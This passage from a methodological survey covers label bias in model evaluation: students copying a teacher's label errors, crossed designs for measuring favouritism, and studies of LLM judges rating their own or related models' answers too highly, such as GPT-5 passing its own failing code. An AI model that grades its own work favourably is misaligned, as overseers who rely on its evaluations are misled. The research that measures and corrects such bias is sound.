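A machine-made reference can also lower a student's score. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients in which both radiologists and an nnU-Net had outlined the tumour. They trained their own nnU-Net on the radiologists' labels and scored it against both sets of labels.

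| | Neck scans | Breast scans |
|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher | Both nnU-Nets | Both nnU-Nets |
| Teacher's training data | Expert labels from the student's own dataset | An outside dataset |
| Student's Dice against experts | 0.897 | 0.745 |
| Student's Dice against the teacher | 0.973 | 0.718 |
| Age gap against experts | 0.027 | 0.040 |
| Age gap against the teacher | 0.006 | 0.056 |

(The age gaps compare medians for the neck scans and averages for the breast scans.)

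The teacher's labels were worse for younger patients, so scoring the student against them exaggerated its weakness with that group by 40%. Parikh and colleagues call this the **biased ruler** effect.

The student and teacher shared an architecture here too, yet the student's score fell. A shared architecture is therefore not enough to inflate a score. Shared training labels are the more likely cause of the inflation in the neck scans, but tumours are also harder to outline than vertebrae, and the neck student had trained partly on machine-made labels.

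Parikh and colleagues also trained an nnU-Net on the teacher's labels and tested it against the radiologists' labels. It had a lower average Dice than the student trained on expert labels (0.713 compared with 0.745) and a larger age gap (0.066 compared with 0.040). They did not report its score against the teacher's labels, so we can't tell whether a test against those labels would rank the worse student higher.

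### MedFormer and the Touchstone benchmark

Real benchmarks seldom provide two sets of labels for the same scans, which makes a suspicious ranking hard to interpret. In *Touchstone Benchmark*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024) invited the inventors of 19 segmentation algorithms to train them on the same 5,195 abdominal scans. They then tested the algorithms mainly on 5,160 scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital, which radiologists had labelled by hand, and 743 scans from TotalSegmentator, which had AI-assisted labels.

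The table shows average Dice over nine organs and vessels, in per cent, for some of the models.

| Model | Design | Johns Hopkins | TotalSegmentator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt | Convolutional, in nnU-Net | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| MedFormer | Convolutional and transformer, outside nnU-Net | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| STU-Net-L | Convolutional, in nnU-Net | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| U-Net | Convolutional, in nnU-Net | 88.9 | 82.3 |
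| ResEncL | Convolutional, in nnU-Net | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| UniSeg | Convolutional, in nnU-Net | 88.8 | 78.7 |
| NexToU | Convolutional and graph, in nnU-Net | 87.8 | 72.9 |

MedFormer tied with MedNeXt for first place on the manual labels. On the AI-assisted labels, it trailed six of the eight models built with nnU-Net, by up to 3 points. Earlier nnU-Nets had proposed many of those labels, so the result is consistent with convolutional nnU-Nets scoring higher by repeating an earlier nnU-Net's mistakes.

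However, the scans changed along with the labels. The Johns Hopkins scans came from two scanners, and all the patients had received a contrast agent. The TotalSegmentator scans were taken at several institutes in Switzerland, some with contrast and some without, and often showed only part of the abdomen. The gallbladder was missing from about 82% of these scans, and each kidney from about 60%. An architecture could lose accuracy on such scans even if the labels were perfect.

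Some of the detailed results are also hard to explain by the labels alone. UniSeg and NexToU both use nnU-Net, but they scored lower than MedFormer. NexToU's poor result probably came from its settings, which left out a step that adjusts for scans with few slices to save time. The gap between MedFormer and the plain U-Net also varied with the test scans. It was 2.3 points on the 743 scans but only 0.3 points on TotalSegmentator's official test set of 59 scans, which was labelled in the same way, although 59 scans are too few for a precise comparison.

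Software may also have contributed to MedFormer's deficit. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested a transformer design called SwinUNETR within two frameworks. On scans of kidney tumours it scored 81.3 in nnU-Net and 52.8 in a rival framework, a far larger difference than MedFormer's deficit. MedFormer's developers set it up outside nnU-Net, partly by trial and error. Bassi and colleagues say that their results don't support firm conclusions about architecture.

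A similar problem affects the original evaluation of TotalSegmentator. Wasserthal and colleagues compared their model with an nnU-Net trained on BTCV, a public dataset from another hospital. On their own test set, their model scored 0.932 and the nnU-Net scored 0.871. On BTCV, the scores were 0.849 and 0.839. The hospital and the labels again changed together, so either could explain the smaller lead.

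To find out whether the labels caused MedFormer's deficit, radiologists would have to relabel some TotalSegmentator scans from scratch. If the deficit shrank on those same scans, the labels would be at least partly responsible. If it stayed the same, the cause would be the scans or the models' settings.

### Correcting the aorta labels

Touchstone also provides a test of repairing training labels, with manual labels to confirm the result. The training set combined 16 public datasets whose annotators had followed different rules, and some had left out part of the upper aorta. Bassi and colleagues built a tool that flags labels with implausible shapes. It found errors in 32.4% of the aorta labels and 2.6% of the kidney labels. Radiologists then corrected the labels with help from AI, which reduced these rates to 5.4% and 0.6%.

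Retraining ResEncL on the corrected labels raised its aorta score from 81.4 to 88.0 on the Johns Hopkins scans and from 73.8 to 84.2 on the TotalSegmentator scans. Because the Johns Hopkins labels are manual, the gain there can't come from copying the AI that helped with the corrections. The remaining error rate of 5.4% is less certain, since the tool that guided the corrections probably misses some kinds of error.

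The kidney scores barely changed on the Johns Hopkins scans. Bassi and colleagues conclude that current models tolerate a moderate rate of label errors but not a high one. But the kind of error may matter as much as the rate, because the aorta errors followed a regular pattern and the kidney errors may not have.

Two other models had much better aorta scores on the Johns Hopkins scans, even though they trained on the uncorrected labels. UCTransNet, a hybrid of convolutional and transformer parts, scored 86.5, and NexToU scored 86.4. UCTransNet's result is surprising because its average over all nine structures was the second lowest in the benchmark. These two architectures may be less prone to copying the label error, which left out part of the aorta. Other explanations are possible, since NexToU was designed partly for blood vessels and both models did worse than ResEncL on the aorta in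 TotalSegmentator's scans. Retraining all three on the corrected labels would help to decide, because UCTransNet and NexToU should gain less than ResEncL if they had copied little of the error.

### How many gold labels a comparison needs

A modest number of gold labels can settle a large difference between two students. Take students A and B from the worked example of a reversed ranking, whose true scores were 87% and 95%. Suppose experts label 200 random items, with these results:

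| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **B right** | 168 | 22 |
| **B wrong** | 6 | 4 |

B alone is right on 11% of the items and A alone on 3%, so B leads by 8 points. To find the margin of error, give each item +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 otherwise. If b and c are the shares of items with +1 and −1, the average is b − c and the average square is b + c. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so for n items the 95% margin is about

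1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Here that is 1.96 × √((0.14 − 0.0064) / 200), or about 5 points. B's true lead is probably between 3 and 13 points. The 200 labels are enough to show that B is better, but only roughly by how much.

Detecting smaller differences between students takes many more labels. The next table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming, as in the example, that exactly one student is right on 14% of items.

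| True difference | Random items needed | Of these, items with exactly one student right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 170 | 24 |
| 4 points | 680 | 96 |
| 2 points | 2,700 | 380 |
| 1 point | 11,000 | 1,500 |

Detecting a difference half as large between two models takes roughly four times as many test items. This is a problem for leaderboards, where the best models are often within a point of each other. When Bassi and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from their test sets, the rankings were most stable for the 5,160 Johns Hopkins scans and least stable for the 59 scans in TotalSegmentator's official test. Models in the middle of the table changed rank the most. Adding more silver labels also makes a ranking more stable, but it doesn't remove the teacher's errors.

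The calculation treats the items as independent. But scans of one patient tend to produce similar errors, so they carry less information than the same number of scans from different patients. The 18 series that Giebeler and colleagues used, for instance, came from four people. A tester with data like this should sample patients rather than scans, and base the margin of error on the number of patients.

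### Labelling only the disagreements

Most of the 200 labels in the example don't affect the difference between the students' scores, because only items on which A and B disagree can put one ahead of the other. When they give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item counts as 0 whatever its gold label is.

Running two trained students on unlabelled items takes little compute, so a tester can find the disagreements before asking experts for labels. If the task has only two possible answers, A and B disagree on 28 of the 200 items, and the experts can skip the other 172. If the task has more than two, the students may also disagree on items they both get wrong. These items still need gold labels, because the tester can't know in advance that both answers are wrong.

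The effort saved can go into a larger test. When each item has two possible answers, 200 expert labels can cover all the disagreements in a pool of about 1,430 random items. The margin of error falls from about 5 points to about 2 for the same expert work.

If there are too many disagreements to label them all, the tester should label a random sample, since picking the most striking cases could favour one student. The experts should not see the students' answers or the teacher's label, or the new labels will not be independent of the models.

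This method measures the difference between two students, but not how accurate either is. It also misses every error that both students copied from the teacher, because they agree on those items. To estimate true scores, error-copy rates and recovery rates, you need a separate random sample that includes items on which the students agree.

In segmentation, two students disagree on some voxels in almost every scan. Experts can't label only those voxels, because the undisputed ones also enter the Dice formula. The tester can instead subtract one student's Dice from the other's for each scan and calculate the standard deviation s of these differences. The 95% margin for the mean difference over n scans is then about 1.96 × s/√n. If s were 6 points, 76 scans would give a margin of about 1.3 points.

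## Comparing label sources across model families

Juni and colleagues scored one student against both expert and machine-made labels, which shows how much the machine-made labels inflate that student's score. To find out whether those labels would inflate a competing student's score just as much, a tester needs to score at least two students against each of at least two label sources.

### The crossed design

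The scores form a grid, with a row for each label source and a column for each model under test. One row should be gold. Each score then has four parts:

score = overall average + row effect + column effect + interaction

The row effect is how much a label source raises or lowers the scores of all the models. The column effect is how well a model scores regardless of the source, which includes its real quality. The **interaction** is the extra score a particular model gets from a particular source after accounting for both effects. Favouritism is an interaction because the favoured model gains more than the other models do. The extra score is called **self-bias** if the labels come from the model itself, and **family bias** if they come from another model in its family.

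When only one model is tested, a row effect can look like favouritism. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tests language models on turning scientific papers into policy briefs. On one task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 10 to 12 points lower when DeepSeek-R1 supplied the prompts instead of OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o's result alone could have suggested that each source's prompts favour models from the same company. But DeepSeek-V3 dropped about as much despite being related to DeepSeek-R1, so almost all of the drop was a row effect.

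For two models, A and B, and labels from each, the interaction takes two subtractions:

own-label advantage = ½ × [(A − B on A's labels) − (A − B on B's labels)]

Subtracting one model's score from the other's within a row removes the effect of a label source that gives both models higher scores. Subtracting one row's gap from the other's then removes any real difference in quality between the models. The result is the average lead a model has over the other on its own labels.

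### Two parsers and three sets of labels

A parser works out the grammar of a sentence by finding, for each word, the word it depends on and the type of link. In "dogs chase cats", it should mark "cats" as the object of "chase". People often make test sets for parsers by correcting a parser's output. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured how this affects the scores of two parsers, Turbo and RBG, trained on the same sentences.

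They used 360 sentences by learners of English and five trained annotators, whose roles they drew at random for each sentence:

1. One annotator parsed the sentence from scratch, and a second corrected the result.
2. A third corrected Turbo's output.
3. A fourth corrected RBG's output.
4. The fifth compared the three finished versions wherever they differed.

The people who corrected or compared labels did not know whether a person or a parser had produced them. Each score is the percentage of words with both the right link and the right type.

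| Labels | Turbo | RBG | Turbo's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 82.29 | 82.05 | +0.24 |
| Edited from Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 | +4.30 |
| Edited from RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 | −3.45 |

The parsers tie on the human labels, and each scores higher than the other on labels edited from its own output. The parser-specific advantage is the average of the two leads, (4.30 + 3.45)/2, or 3.88 points.

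Each parser also scores higher on the other parser's labels than on the human ones. Turbo gains 2.13 points (84.42 − 82.29) and RBG gains 2.81 (84.86 − 82.05). The average gain, 2.47 points, is the shared inflation. The two parts add up to 6.35 points, which is how much higher a parser scores, on average, on its own labels than on the human ones.

A tester without human labels could still calculate the 3.88, but not the 2.47. The own-label advantage would be the same if all four scores on the edited labels were ten points higher, so the tester couldn't detect inflation that both parsers share from those scores alone.

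The four numbers also can't show which source is biased. They would be the same if Turbo really were 4.30 points better, its labels were fair, and RBG's labels shifted the comparison by 7.75 points. The human row rules this out because it puts Turbo's real lead at 0.24 points. Turbo's labels therefore shift the comparison by 4.06 points in Turbo's favour, and RBG's labels shift it by 3.69 points in RBG's favour.

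The fifth annotator's choices help show how much of the extra credit was undeserved. When an annotator had accepted a label from one parser that differed from both the other parser's output and the human label, the fifth annotator preferred the human label about 80% of the time. When both parsers agreed against the human label, the fifth annotator preferred the human label only 58% of the time for links and 52% for their types. The parser-specific advantage therefore seems to come mostly from mistakes, while some of the shared inflation may come from words on which the human label was wrong or two answers were defensible.

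The 3.88-point gain is self-bias, because each parser's labels started as its own output. Berzak and colleagues did not test whether a second parser of the same design would also have gained.

### Models that write their own tests

A language model can write a whole test, including the questions and the answer key. If it then does unusually well on that test, the reason could be the wording, the choice of subjects or the errors in the key. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured these separately. Because tests differ in difficulty, they began with a relative score:

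relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test

Self-bias is a model's relative score on a test it made minus its relative score on a human-made test. To find the causes of self-bias, the study changed one part of the human-made test at a time and measured how much the model's relative score rose.

| Source of bias | Questions | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
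| Style | Written by people, reworded by the model | Human |
| Subject | Written by the model, reworded by people | Human |
| Wrong labels | Written by people | The model's |

Seven models served as test writers, test takers and references. These are the average results:

| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Subject | 0.025 | 0.008 |
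| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |

If the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about six percentage points. Wrong labels make up 67% of the sum of the three parts of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. That sum exceeds the total self-bias by 33% and 19% respectively, so the parts must overlap. Wrong labels are still clearly the largest part, which means a model gains most on its own test by repeating the mistakes it made in the answer key.

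Having people reword and label so many questions was impractical, so OpenAI's o3-mini did this instead. This weakens the estimate for subjects more than the estimate for wrong labels, which needs only existing human questions and answers.

The relative score also has a blind spot. Dividing by the reference models' average cancels anything that helps all the models equally, so the method misses shared inflation even though it includes a human-made test. A gold row can be unfair too. Some models had a negative bias on almost every machine-written test, which Yuan and colleagues trace to those models having seen the human-made tests during training. (Most of their paper is about a method for removing self-bias, which belongs with other ways of correcting labels.)

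In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) let each model grade the answers as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text scored its translations. The table shows each model's average rank, where 1 is best.

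| Test written and graded by | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | **1.22** | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | **1.12** |

Each of the three models ranks itself first, and at most one can be right. Xu and colleagues measure this bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it. For Claude Opus 4 this is 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55, compared with −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.26 for Gemini.

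Grading with an independent translation metric shrank the bias to −0.09 for Claude, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.12 for Gemini. Most of Claude's advantage therefore came from grading, while most of GPT-4.1's came from writing the texts. In Bemba and Aymara, each model wrote repetitively in its own way, and choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias.

On open-ended questions in English and Korean, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude. Xu and colleagues conclude that the problem mostly affects languages the models write poorly. GPT-4.1 is an exception, with a bias of about −0.21 in English and Korean and −0.22 in Bemba. All of these calculations use the other two models' judgments in place of gold labels, so they can't detect inflation that all three models share.

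When a model ranks itself first, the ranking may be correct. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded seven models as assistants that answer students' questions about policy, and ranked itself first. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, which were not among the seven, also ranked GPT-5.4 first.

### Allowing for real quality

A language model that grades other models' answers is usually called a judge. It is also a teacher in the sense used here, because its verdicts serve as test labels. In *League of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI judges scored answers from OpenAI models at 79.9 on average and answers from other models at 70.9. The nine-point gap could be due to bias, or OpenAI's models could have given better answers.

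Comparing judges avoids much of this problem. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to make 9,312 choices between pairs of answers. No judge graded its own answers, though it could grade those of a different-sized model from the same family. The numbers here are shares of comparisons won.

| | Qwen | Yi |
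|---|---|---|
| Share its own family's judge gives it | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| Average share that judge gives the other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| **Gap within one judge** | **0.160** | **−0.004** |
| Average share it gets from the other families' judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| **Gap between judges** | **0.076** | **0.076** |

Qwen and Yi are equally biased when the answers are held fixed and only the judge changes. The same calculation gives a bias of 8.4 percentage points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. A comparison within a single judge makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, but all the judges together rated Qwen's answers the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

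This simple comparison between judges works only because each judge has the same number of wins to give out. If judges can award any score, some will be more lenient than others, and the tester has to allow for that too.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do this with a regression, which estimates several influences on a score at once:

judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + β × human score + γ × (1 if the answer is the judge's own) + λ × (1 if it is a relative's) + adjustment for the criterion + error

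The human score is the gold row, and β measures how closely the judge follows it. The two terms that matter are the interactions γ (self-bias) and λ (family bias).

A simplified example with one judge shows why the comparison has to include the human score. Let β be 0.8 and γ be 0.25, and ignore the other terms. If both answers have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the rival's 0.40, so the gap equals the bias of 0.25. Now keep the rival's human score at 0.5. If the judge's own answer has a human score of 0.9, the judge gives it 0.97, and the gap of 0.57 is more than twice the bias. If its own answer has a human score of only 0.3, the judge gives it 0.49, and the gap of 0.09 is just over a third of the bias.

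Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three people scored each answer on up to six criteria, such as completeness and factual accuracy. The same nine models then acted as judges. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed little bias towards theirs, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Many of the effects were small, but the models' average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1, and a self-bias of about 0.02 was as large as the difference between the average scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

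If the human scores are noisy, they capture only part of the difference in quality, and the regression can attribute the rest to γ or λ. Spiliopoulou and colleagues report modest agreement between raters by one standard measure (0.28, where 1 is perfect), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. When they replaced the human ratings with other models' ratings, GPT and Claude judges still favoured their own families. A preference that people don't share, such as one for long answers, could also be mistaken for self-bias, but adding a term for length barely changed the estimates.

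### Three kinds of relatedness

Judges can favour models that are related to them only through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied students that learn from one model's answers and then face a judge related to that model. They distinguish three relationships between the model that wrote the training answers and the judge:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
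- They belong to the same family, with a similar architecture and overlapping training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered 30,000 prompts. One copy of Mistral-7B was trained on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini's. GPT-4o and Gemini then both judged the two trained copies against each other.

The **preference leakage score** compares a student's win rate under its related judge with its average win rate under both judges. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time under GPT-4o and 40% under Gemini, its average is 50% and its score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. The final score is the average of the two students' scores.

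| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral student of the judge generated the training answers for a new Mistral student. The extra step barely weakened the effect.

The two students in each comparison had the same architecture and starting weights. Only their training answers differed, so the students' architecture can't explain why each judge preferred one of them. Style explains part of that preference, because leakage between a GPT and a Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model reworded the answers to neutralise their style.

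Leakage does not always occur, even when the judge wrote the training answers. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as judges, the score for Mistral students was −0.1%. The low figure for different series is hard to interpret because the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker as well as less closely related to the models that wrote the answers. Inconsistent verdicts from weaker judges would also lower the score.

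### Measurements published in 2026

Several benchmarks from 2026 check for favouritism, and most report little. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) scored nine models on 255 puzzles with three judges: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaging their results by model family gives a small grid.

| Judges | Two OpenAI models | Five Anthropic models | OpenAI's lead |
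|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.8% | 50.8% | 17.0 |
| Two Claude models | 67.7% | 50.9% | 16.8 |

The own-family advantage, calculated with the formula used for the parsers, is only about 0.1 points. But the judges' task was easy, because they only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer, and simple text matching had already settled about half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had also extracted the reference answers from longer solutions. Any bias in those references would affect all three judges, so it would not show up in the comparison.

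The grid in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) is less reassuring. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations of the inner workings of neural networks, written by agents built on each model family. On a measure of accuracy, the Gemini agent led the GPT agent by 12 points with the GPT judge and by 23 with the Gemini judge, an own-family advantage of 5.5 points. On description quality, it led by 12 and 9 points, an own-family advantage of −1.5. The paper finds no consistent favouritism, and both judges ranked the agents in almost the same order, but a 5.5-point advantage would be enough to reverse the ranking of agents with closer scores.

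*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, used GPT-5.4 as its judge. GPT-5.5 scored 52.6%, between Claude Haiku 4.5 at 51.2% and GLM-5 at 55.2%. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), human experts supplied reference labels. Each judge agreed with the experts least often when grading models from its own provider, which the paper takes as evidence against leniency. But low agreement doesn't show the direction of the errors, since a judge could disagree by being either too lenient or too harsh.

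Favouritism was much clearer when judges had to work out for themselves whether an answer was right. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether a piece of code would pass a given test, then ran the test and counted how often each judge said failing code would pass. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct overall, so its high ratio partly reflects how rarely it made the mistake with other models' code.

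GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups when Pombal and colleagues compared only code that was similarly difficult for the judges, so the ratio probably isn't just a result of stronger models making mistakes that are harder to spot. A likely reason is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code misunderstands it again when checking the code, which would be the same mechanism as the wrong-label bias in *SILENCER*.

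On a medical benchmark without such tests, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points out of 100 higher than the majority verdict of five other judges did. It did not similarly inflate the score of GPT-oss-120B, a model from the same family, so it showed self-bias but no family bias on this benchmark.

### The full test of architecture

All of these studies compare whole models or families, which differ in training data, size and developer as well as architecture. A test of architecture alone would cross teachers and students of known designs:

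1. Choose two architectures, such as a convolutional network and a transformer. Split the data into one part for training teachers, one for training students and one for testing.
2. Train at least three teachers of each architecture on the same gold labels, from different random weights. Keep versions that are equally accurate on separate gold labels.
3. Have every teacher label the students' training data and the test data.
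4. For each teacher, train at least three students of each architecture on its labels, with the same effort spent on tuning. Train some students of each architecture on gold labels too.
5. Score every student against the gold labels and against every teacher's labels.

With three teachers of each architecture and three students of each per teacher, this makes 36 students, plus those trained on gold labels.

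The teachers have to be equally accurate because a weaker one gives the students more errors to copy. Two teachers with the same accuracy can still make different kinds of mistakes, and the test is meant to show which students learn those mistakes easily.

The most informative number is the students' error-copy rate. Suppose that all the teachers are 90% accurate and the average rates are as follows:

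| Teacher | Convolutional student | Transformer student |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 60% | 40% |
| Transformer | 45% | 55% |

The advantage of a shared architecture is ½ × [(60 − 40) − (45 − 55)], or 15 percentage points. A tenth of the labels are wrong, so this adds 1.5 points to the label score if the students do equally well on the other labels. That could reverse the ranking of two students whose true scores differ by less than 1.5 points. If the convolutional student had copied 20 points more of the wrong labels than the other student from both kinds of teacher, this advantage would be zero. The convolutional student would be better at copying in general, and labels from either kind of teacher would raise its relative score.

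Training students on gold labels measures how much of the effect occurs without copying. These students have never seen a teacher's mistakes, so if they still agree more with wrong labels from a teacher of their own architecture, the shared architecture must lead both to the same errors.

The tester should calculate the interaction separately for several pairs of teachers and check that it has the same sign each time. Repeating only the students' training is not enough, because all the students of one teacher learn from the same wrong labels. Training 18 students from a single teacher of each kind would show only how those two teachers' mistakes spread.

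No published study appears to have run this test in full. Abnar and colleagues came close when they paired transformer and LSTM teachers with students of both kinds. Applying the formula to their results for the plain transformer and the LSTM gives students an advantage of 0.2 points in *true* accuracy when the teacher shares their architecture. But the teachers were not equally accurate, and Abnar and colleagues did not score students against the teachers' labels.

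*Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data* (2019) paired fully connected and convolutional networks as teachers and students, using small images of digits and clothing. Both kinds of student again did better with a teacher of their own kind, though one teacher had about ten times as many parameters as the other. These results suggest that a shared architecture helps a student learn what its teacher gets right, but neither study measured whether it also helps the student learn its teacher's mistakes.

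Other work covers only part of the design. Ren and colleagues compared equally accurate teachers of different types, but only with transformer students. *Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation* (2022) uses only transformer teachers and convolutional students, on ImageNet. The goal is to make the students more accurate, so it reports their accuracy on ImageNet's own labels.

### Separating architecture from shared data and weights

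A student model may copy a related teacher's mistakes because the two share an architecture, training data or starting weights. A tester can separate these causes by starting with a student that shares all three with its teacher and changing one at a time.

| Change | How to make it | What a fall in copying would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Give the student new random weights | Shared weights contributed |
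| Earlier training data | Train student and teacher on different halves of the gold data before the student learns from the teacher | Shared data contributed |
| Architecture | Give the student a different design, with new weights and the same data | Shared architecture contributed |

Two different architectures can't share starting weights, because their weights don't correspond. The fair baseline for the third change is therefore a student with the teacher's architecture but new starting weights. If the baseline also shared the teacher's starting weights, the comparison would combine the effects of changing the architecture and changing the starting weights.

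If both kinds of teacher learn from the same gold labels, mistakes in those labels can reach both sets of silver labels. These mistakes would then raise every student's score, as the shared inflation did for the parsers, and researchers would need gold labels from another source to detect them.

With commercial language models, a tester can show that favouritism exists but can rarely find its cause, because developers seldom disclose their training data. Models from different companies may also descend from the same base model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studies judges that handle both images and text. Among models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 possible pairings of a judge with another model showed a positive bias. These models share inherited weights and data as well as a design, so the result doesn't show whether architecture caused the bias. Open models with published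 training data, such as Pythia, are better suited to testing the effect of architecture, although someone would have to train a second architecture on the same text.

The networks also have to match in size and in the software around them. In tests by Isensee and colleagues, changing only the framework moved a transformer's score by 19 times the 1.5-point effect in the example above.

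## Finding out what a suspect student relies on

A student's label score is higher than its true score whenever it repeats more of its teacher's wrong labels than it corrects. The gap alone doesn't show whether the student has learned a cue that explains the teacher's errors or whether both models get the same hard items wrong. Five checks help to distinguish these cases. The two easiest mostly need predictions and gold labels, while the others involve training a small model, editing inputs or examining the student's internal features.

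### Copied errors and a baseline

A tester should first measure the student's error-copy and recovery rates on the gold items that the teacher got wrong. The tester should then repeat the measurement on a twin, a student that has the same architecture and starting weights but was trained on gold labels. The difference between the two error-copy rates estimates how much of the copying comes from the teacher's labels.

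In the worked example of a reversed ranking, Student A copied 80 of its teacher's 100 errors. If its twin makes 30 of the same errors, the teacher's labels account for about 50 of the 80. If the twin makes 75 of them, the labels account for only about five, and hard items are the more likely cause of the rest.

The twin is necessary because models often choose the same wrong answer without learning from each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 open models on another leaderboard, pairs with the same base architecture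 shared wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for company, size and accuracy. A baseline with a different architecture could therefore make the suspect appear to copy more than it does.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this check. The researchers trained larger language models on labels from small ones across 15 text tasks, and separately trained the larger models on correct labels. On test items where the teacher was wrong and the model trained on correct labels was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. The other 28% are the best candidates for copied errors, because the student could have learned to answer them correctly. Where the teacher was right and the model trained on correct labels was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time,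 so it had also learned things from the teacher that the larger model had not learned from correct labels.

A consistent mistake in the gold labels can cause a false alarm. The twin learns the mistake and the suspect does not, so the suspect's correct answers look like copied errors. The check can miss real copying if the twin had too few gold labels to learn the task, because it then gets many of the items the teacher got wrong wrong too. A small sample can also hide copying. A teacher that is 90% accurate gets only about 20 of 200 gold items wrong, and an error-copy rate of 50% measured on 20 items has a margin of error of about 22 points.

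A tester can find some shared errors without any gold labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of statements to two language models. Exactly one statement in each pair was true, as with "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and the tester does not need to know which statement is false. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers this way. In the rest, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which cannot be distinguished from two correct answers without gold labels.

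### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most items even if they have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called **error consistency**. It counts two models as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong. For independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

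and error consistency, written as kappa (κ), is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

Suppose a teacher and a student are each 90% accurate. Chance alone gives an agreement of 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. If they actually agree on 94% of items, kappa is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. Out of 1,000 items, the results look like this:

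| | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 870 | 810 |
| Only the teacher right | 30 | 90 |
| Only the student right | 30 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 70 | 10 |

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa as the share of items on which a student copies its teacher's result. This assumes that the copied items are chosen at random and that the student answers the rest independently, with the same accuracy as the teacher. A kappa of 0.67 would then correspond to copying on two-thirds of the items.

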